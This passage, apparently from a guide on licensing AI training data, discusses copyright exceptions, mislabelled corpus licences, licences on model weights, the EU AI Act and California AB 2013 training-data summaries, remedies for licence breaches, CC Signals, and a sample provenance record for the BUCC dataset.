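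The public domain also differs between countries. A German novel published in 1925 by an author who died in 1960 is out of copyright in the United States but protected in Germany until the end of 2030. The Common Pile includes books because they are old enough to be out of copyright under US law, so a European developer cannot assume that all of them are out of copyright in Europe.

These collections also contain wrong licence labels. Dynaword lists Danish Wikipedia as CC0 instead of CC BY-SA, so a user might republish that part without the required credit. Kandpal's team removed wikis full of song lyrics, and found websites with notices such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". They had no reliable way to detect licences automatically, so they often read the pages themselves.

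### Is the exercise necessary?

People who think fair use or the EU text and data mining exceptions cover training can object that replacing restricted data gives up good text unnecessarily, since a company could train on BY-NC text as freely as on CC0.

Bommarito and colleagues reply that fair use is an uncertain defence and that a developer who wins on it may still face a contract claim. They are right that the defence is uncertain, and the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross has since strengthened that point. They are also right about contract claims from websites that make users accept their terms, but not about Wikipedia. Its CC BY-SA licence does not apply where a copyright exception does, so a successful fair use defence would also defeat the claim they describe for breach of the licence.

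Kandpal and colleagues also argue for openly licensed text on grounds of consent. Many website owners began blocking AI crawlers in 2023, which suggests that they object to training on their content even where the law allows it. But an open licence is weaker evidence of consent than it may seem. Kandpal and colleagues concede that it doesn't show that the owner considered AI training, and someone who chose CC BY for a blog in 2012 probably didn't. They call their work a first step.

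The best argument for openly licensed text is that it can be published. The EU mining exceptions don't cover publishing data, and The Pile lost material to takedown notices. A team that wants others to repeat its experiments needs text that it can share. Langlais and colleagues built Common Corpus so that people could release it lawfully without relying on fair use, and *Under the Influence* uses it because it can be shared again. A company that never publishes its training data gains much less from filtering by licence, mainly protection against an adverse court ruling.

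Some developers fine-tune one model on all their data and another on only the openly licensed part. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a private model fine-tuned on every available article, including 1,226 that were under restrictive terms or had no stated licence. It also describes a released model whose final fine-tuning used only articles that were under CC BY or CC0 or in the public domain. However, the released model started from weights trained on medical abstracts whose licences had not been checked individually. Those weights were built on Qwen3-4B, whose Apache licence covers only the weights, not the training data.

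## Licensing and documenting the finished model or corpus

A developer who publishes a model has to choose a licence for its weights, and the terms of the training data don't settle that choice. Three translation models, all trained mostly on text from the web, came out under three different licences:

| Model | Main training text | Licence on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 (Meta, 2020) | Sentence pairs from CCMatrix and CCAligned | MIT |
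| NLLB-200 (Meta, 2022) | Similar web pairs, public corpora and some new translations | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| MADLAD-400 (Google, 2023) | Web pages from Common Crawl | Apache-2.0 |

Meta released two models trained on the same kind of text under opposite terms. On the model card for NLLB-200, Meta describes it as a research model not released for production use, and warns against using it on medical or legal texts. The non-commercial (NC) condition on NLLB-200 therefore probably reflects concern about bad translations more than the terms of its training data.

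The noncommercial condition allows the Wikimedia Foundation to run NLLB-200 to help volunteers translate Wikipedia articles, but it bars an agency from running the model on a client's contract. The condition doesn't extend to the translations, because Meta has no rights in a translation of someone else's text. A hobbyist who translates her own novel with NLLB-200 for fun can later sell the translation.

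The condition may not bind anyone, because copyright may not protect the weights. US law requires a human author, and a training program set the weights' values. Engineers choose the data and the settings, but that may not make them authors in law. In *Keeping the Internet Human*, a set of slides from Creative Commons, Hollich (2026) advises people to ask whether copyright protects something made with AI before they license it. An EU publisher might claim a database right instead, but that right covers collections of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight is hardly such an item.

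A company that relies on this argument to use NLLB-200 commercially is taking a risk, because the question is unsettled. A publisher who wants restrictions that apply even without copyright needs a contract that users accept before they download the model, as Meta requires for Llama.

The noncommercial condition on NLLB-200 applies to fine-tuned versions to whatever extent it is enforceable. Under clause 3(a)(4), in SPDX's copy of the licence, a developer may choose other terms for the changes, provided those terms do not prevent recipients from complying with the original licence. An Apache-2.0 label on the fine-tuned model would lead users to think they could sell a service built on it, although Meta's part would still be under BY-NC. Putting the whole model under BY-NC avoids this confusion.

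### What a model licence can promise

An Apache-2.0 label on a model covers only the rights of the people who made the weights. The publisher doesn't promise that the weights are free of other people's text, because Apache-2.0, MIT and CC BY-NC 4.0 all disclaim any warranty against infringement.

Companies that want a model's developer to protect them against copyright claims usually have to pay for it. IBM, for example, promises this protection for its Granite models to customers of its paid platform, but not to people who download the same weights from Hugging Face under Apache-2.0.

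The publisher of a model like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can still describe its rights accurately. It could state that Apache-2.0 covers its own rights in the weights, list the 21 training datasets with the terms of each, and mark the nine for which it found no licence. A company could then decide whether those nine are a problem for it.

The drawback for publishers is that rights holders can use the same list to see whom to complain to. This may be one reason publishers name the data for only about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. Two laws, one in the EU and one in California, now require some developers to say what data they used.

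### The EU's copyright policy and training summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations of text and data mining rights, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. Both duties also apply to providers who release their weights under an open licence.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that does only one narrow task doesn't count, so the makers of embedding models or translation models like NLLB-200 probably don't have these duties, though chatbot makers likely do.

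Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), that person's summary needs to name the original model but cover only the data used for the modification.

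The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, did not move that date. It postponed other rules, including those for high-risk systems, which will apply from December 2027 or August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

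Providers have to write the summary on the Commission's form, which covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It doesn't cover text that a finished model looks up while answering. The detail required depends on how the provider got the text:

- Public datasets: the provider names the large ones and describes the rest. The form treats a dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content.
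- Data licensed from rights holders: little detail, because the rights holders already know about the deal.
- Other private datasets: a general description, unless it is publicly known that the provider used them.
- Text that the provider scraped: the names and behaviour of its crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
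- Text written by AI models: the names of the models, if they are general-purpose models on the market.

If a provider's only public text were the whole of OPUS, and size were measured in sentence pairs, five corpora would pass the 3% mark: OpenSubtitles, NLLB, CCMatrix, ParaCrawl and CCAligned. The TED talks, which have one of the strictest licences in the collection, would fall short at 0.23%. Real providers mix such corpora with trillions of tokens of other text, so even OpenSubtitles might be covered only by a general description.

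The domain list has a similar gap. It covers only pages scraped by or for the provider, so a Finnish hotel whose website is in ParaCrawl won't find its domain there if the provider downloaded ParaCrawl. At most, the hotel will find the name of the corpus, and it would have to know that ParaCrawl includes its pages. The Commission recommends that providers answer rights holders who ask whether a particular domain was scraped, but this is voluntary. The AI Office doesn't check individual works either.

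A provider that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most large providers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 for their copyright policy. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to crawl only lawfully accessible pages, avoid known piracy sites, obey robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable reservations, reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and accept complaints from rights holders. A draft would also have required signatories to look into datasets crawled by others. The final version dropped this measure, which is a large omission for anyone concerned with public corpora. The code is voluntary, but providers who don't sign must show that they comply in another way. Meta declined to sign when the code was published.

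Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively for published summaries and by 12 January 2026 had found only five, none from the major providers. Providers faced little pressure at that stage. ERCIM News reported that the AI Office had promised not to act against signatories still putting the code into practice during the first year.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect. Mätzler represents providers before the Office and had found it very cooperative until then. The Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that these companies can use the channel to complain about a provider's documentation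 or copyright policy. A start-up can therefore complain if it can't find out what data was used to train the chatbot model it builds on.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the training datasets on their websites, covering twelve points. It applies to systems that the public in California can use, including free ones, if the developer has released or substantially modified them since the start of 2022. Some systems for security, aviation and defence are exempt. A translation service probably counts as generative, so its developer may have to publish this summary even if the EU duty doesn't apply.

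| | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, description of the rest | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Licensed data | Little detail | Whether the developer bought or licensed any |
| Scraped text | Crawlers, period and top domains | Sources and period of collection |
| Copyright | Measures taken to respect reservations | Whether the data includes protected works or is all in the public domain |
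| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, in ranges |
| Licence of each dataset | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in the law itself |

The sixth row will disappoint a developer who wants to build on someone else's model, because a provider can meet both sets of rules without stating the terms of any dataset. The Hugging Face card for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is already more useful than either law would require.

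xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the summary would give away trade secrets and that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. The trade-secret argument has some force, because the choice of datasets can be valuable even when anyone can download them. But a developer can comply without revealing how much of each dataset it used or in what order, which is probably the more valuable part.

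Since AB 2013 sets no penalty, California would have to enforce it through general laws such as its unfair competition law. A developer who posts two vague paragraphs of documentation may never be challenged there, but in the EU the same text could lead to a request for information.

### What follows a breach

If a user breaches a Creative Commons 4.0 licence and fixes the breach within thirty days of discovering it, their permission resumes, but only from the day of the fix. Under clause 6(b), the licensor can still seek compensation for the period before that.

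A laboratory that has published Wikipedia passages without credits can fix the breach by adding the credits. It is harder to see how a company would fix having trained a commercial model on BY-NC blog posts without an exception to rely on, because it can delete its copies but can't undo the training. If the weights contain none of the bloggers' wording, deleting the copies is probably the only possible fix. If the model reproduces some posts, selling access to it continues the breach, and the company would have to block those passages or stop selling access.

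Creative Commons licences before 4.0 have no thirty-day rule for fixing a breach, so a user who breaches BY-SA 3.0 loses the permission until the licensor gives a new one. Microsoft's terms for MS MARCO also end the permission automatically on a violation, and they provide no way to restore it.

The effect of withdrawing a corpus depends on the reason. Under clause 6(c), a licensor may stop distributing the material at any time, but doing so does not end the licence. A university that regrets its BY licence can take the files offline, but anyone who already has a copy may keep using and sharing it. A takedown by the real owner is different, because nobody had given valid permission in the first place. For example, the main host of Books3 removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, but other people's copies remained, as did the models trained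 on it.

Nobody has established that a developer who must delete training data must also delete the models trained on it. US copyright law allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times, in its suit against OpenAI, asked for the destruction of models that contain its articles. In the *Bartz* settlement, however, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but not the models. The precedents for deleting models come from privacy law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

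According to 高, the EU's AI Office can order a provider to take a general-purpose model off the market. That power enforces the AI Act, not copyright law, so a provider would more plausibly face such an order for refusing to publish a summary than for using one unlicensed corpus.

If a court finds copies of a text in a model, as the Munich judges did, the developer has poor options. Filters on the output don't remove the text from the weights, and methods for making a model forget particular documents are unreliable. Retraining is affordable for a small embedding model but may be too expensive for a large chatbot.

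### Terms for a new corpus

The maker of a corpus can save its users most of the searching by giving terms for each layer. Suppose the German university with 200,000 blog posts and its own topic labels starts again. Instead of one BY-NC label it could publish this:

| Part | Owner | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | The bloggers, named in the "author" column | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Topic labels | The university | CC BY 4.0 |
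| Selection, files and any database right | The university | CC0 |
| Scripts | The university | MIT |

A company that has a copyright exception for the posts could then use the labels with the university's permission. Under the single BY-NC licence, it needed an exception for the labels too.

Besides the credit for each post, the university should record the date the post was copied and any reservation of mining rights in the blog's robots.txt on that day. Otherwise, a company relying on the EU exception would have to check thousands of blogs, some of which will have closed. According to the notes at the head of the CC BY-NC licence, licensors should secure all the rights they need before applying it and clearly mark any material it doesn't cover. Hollich adds that a complete statement gives the work's title, author, source and licence.

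Hugging Face's licence field can't represent the terms in the table. The university would do best to enter "other" and link to the table, as the GLUE card now does. A filter for commercially usable data would then correctly exclude the posts, but it would also exclude the labels, which can be used commercially. Publishing the labels as a separate dataset, with identification numbers that match the posts, would let the filter include them.

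There are good alternatives to Creative Commons for the maker's own layers. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published CDLA-Permissive-2.0 in 2021 as a short licence specifically for data. It lets anyone use, change and share the data, and the only condition is that people who share it include the text of the agreement. It places no restrictions on "results", which it defines to include machine-learning models, whereas the Creative Commons licences leave open whether their conditions apply to models trained on the data. It doesn't require credit, so a research group that depends on being cited may prefer CC BY.

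### Does a non-commercial licence achieve its aim?

People choose non-commercial (NC) licences for data mainly to stop companies from profiting from it without asking. In AI training, an NC licence prevents this only where the company needs permission to use the data, and copyright exceptions in Japan, the United States and the EU may remove that need.

Common Corpus, the Common Pile and KL3M all leave out text under non-commercial (NC) licences, because their makers wanted data that people could share and use without legal dispute. A laboratory that relies on fair use and doesn't publish its training data can take the same text without anyone noticing. An NC label therefore keeps a corpus away from the teams most likely to credit it and document its use. Such terms are also rarely passed on when data goes into models and applications.

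Guidance that Creative Commons issued in September 2026 recommends the most flexible licence that meets the sharer's goals. Hollich's summary encourages people to choose a licence based on what they want to achieve by sharing, not to impede AI. Some publishers have recommended more restrictive licences. Creative Commons observed in May 2026 that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science papers, was recommending CC BY-NC-ND as a means of control, and that this hindered human collaboration.

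Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, complained that Creative Commons' guide for scientific data offers only CC0 and CC BY, both of which would let corporations train AI models on the data, and doesn't suggest that researchers might want to allow only non-commercial (NC) use. His complaint about the choice of licences is fair, since researchers are entitled to want that restriction, but an NC label would be a weak way to get it.

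NC makes sense when, for example, the maker of a corpus owns the text and sells commercial licences to it. Universities can use the free version, companies can buy a licence from a price list, and in an American court that list is evidence of lost income. A maker in Europe should add a separate machine-readable notice reserving the right to text and data mining. This arguably doesn't add a restriction to the licence, because BY-NC never permitted commercial mining and the notice only removes the legal exception that let companies mine without permission. The notice would be pointless beside a BY licence, which already allows companies to copy the text.

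Copyright is often the wrong tool for aims unrelated to money. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons recalls the 2019 news coverage of a face recognition dataset that IBM had built largely from openly licensed Flickr photographs. The people in the photographs had reason to object, but most of them didn't hold the copyright. Creative Commons responded at the time that copyright is not a good tool for protecting privacy or settling research ethics.

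| What the maker wants | Terms that suit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The widest possible use | CC0 or CDLA-Permissive-2.0 | No duty to credit |
| Wide use, with credit | CC BY | Credit rarely reaches users of a model |
| Open versions of any published adaptation | CC BY-SA | Probably doesn't extend to models |
| Income from companies | CC BY-NC, a paid licence and a mining reservation | No effect on fair use |
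| A test that models haven't seen | Private questions on a scoring server | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Conditions on every user | A contract accepted before download | Doesn't bind people who get a copy elsewhere |

### CC Signals

Creative Commons is trying to provide an option for the last row with CC Signals, which it announced in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Creative Commons introduces CC Signals framework for AI data use* (2025) described a document in which creators specify how AI models may and may not use their content. The first draft let them ask for credit, for a contribution in money or in kind, or for openness in return, but these requests had no legal force. Creative Commons planned to release a first test version (alpha) in November 2025.

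Creative Commons then changed its mind about the requests. It reported that by December 2025 it was testing ways to give them some legal force on Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets. In April 2026 it conceded its community's point that preferences without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power".

CC Signals is now mainly a contract. *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026) describes a standard agreement under which developers would accept conditions in exchange for bulk access to an organisation's collection, for instance through a dataset download. Representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, MIT Open Learning and the Munch Museum, among others, attended a meeting about it in Chicago in early November 2026. Creative Commons expects to release the alpha version in early 2027. Under the plan it published in May 2026, bulk users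 who put a heavy load on the servers might face more conditions, and public-interest uses would face none.

Such a contract can bind a company that needs no permission to copy the text, but only if the company signs it. Most of these collections hold openly licensed or public-domain text, and any of it may appear on a mirror site that doesn't require the contract.

An organisation that distributes volunteers' BY-SA articles is itself a licensee, and clause 2(a)(5) of the licence forbids it to add terms that restrict what recipients may do with them. It can set conditions on the use of its servers, such as payment for a fast connection, but it would have a much weaker legal basis for forbidding training on the articles. The contract can therefore help an organisation recover the cost of heavy downloading, but it won't help much if a blogger wants to keep her own posts out of a chatbot.

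Some in the movement also object on principle that a tool for restricting uses that copyright allows is a betrayal of open sharing. Creative Commons acknowledges this objection and says the disagreement may be irreconcilable. Its *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* reports that experts at the 2026 workshop were also divided. Creative Commons responds that many institutions are already closing their collections, and that access on conditions is better than none. Whether it is right depends on whether those institutions would otherwise have closed their collections, which is hard to know before anyone has used the contract.

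### A record for one dataset

A developer can write a one-page record for each dataset without waiting for others to improve their labels. That is enough to answer most later questions from customers, regulators or rights holders. The example is for a company in Germany that wants to test a commercial embedding model on part of BUCC.

| Entry | BUCC, German–English |
|---|---|
| Version | Training set for the 2017 contest, reused in 2018 |
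| Size | 413,869 German and 399,337 English sentences, including 9,580 planted pairs |
| Copy used | The organisers' files; add the download date, a checksum and anything accepted at registration |
| Wikipedia sentences | Text from December 2016, under CC BY-SA 3.0; the article names are missing |
| Planted sentences | News Commentary version 11, from Project Syndicate; no licence found; WMT permits research use |
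| Answer list | No terms stated; pairs of numbers, so probably unprotected |
| Compiled files | No terms stated; possible database right until the end of 2032 |
| Labels to ignore | CC BY 4.0 at the foot of TensorFlow's page, which covers only the documentation |
| Mining reservation | None in Project Syndicate's 2022 terms; check the current ones |
| Text written by AI | Unlikely, given the date |
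| Planned use | Private test of a commercial model, in Germany |
| Legal ground | EU mining exception for companies (Article 4); lawful access to the commentaries is uncertain |
| Not cleared for | Training, or publishing the files |
| Training-data summaries | No entry needed while nobody trains on it |
| Whom to ask | Project Syndicate about the commentaries; the BUCC organisers about the files |
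| Review | After the German ruling on LAION, due on 17 December 2026 |

The version of the Wikipedia licence is worth recording. Wikipedia moved to BY-SA 4.0 in 2023, so text copied in 2016 came under 3.0. Version 4.0 restores the permission if a breach is corrected within thirty days of its discovery, but 3.0 has no such rule, so someone who republishes those sentences without credit can't rely on a quick correction.

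Each layer has its own row so that new information changes only one of them. If Project Syndicate gives permission to test, the company updates the row for the planted sentences and the legal ground, and the doubt about lawful access no longer matters. If an engineer later wants to train on the corpus, the rows on sources stay the same, but someone has to redo everything from "Planned use" down before anyone copies the first file.
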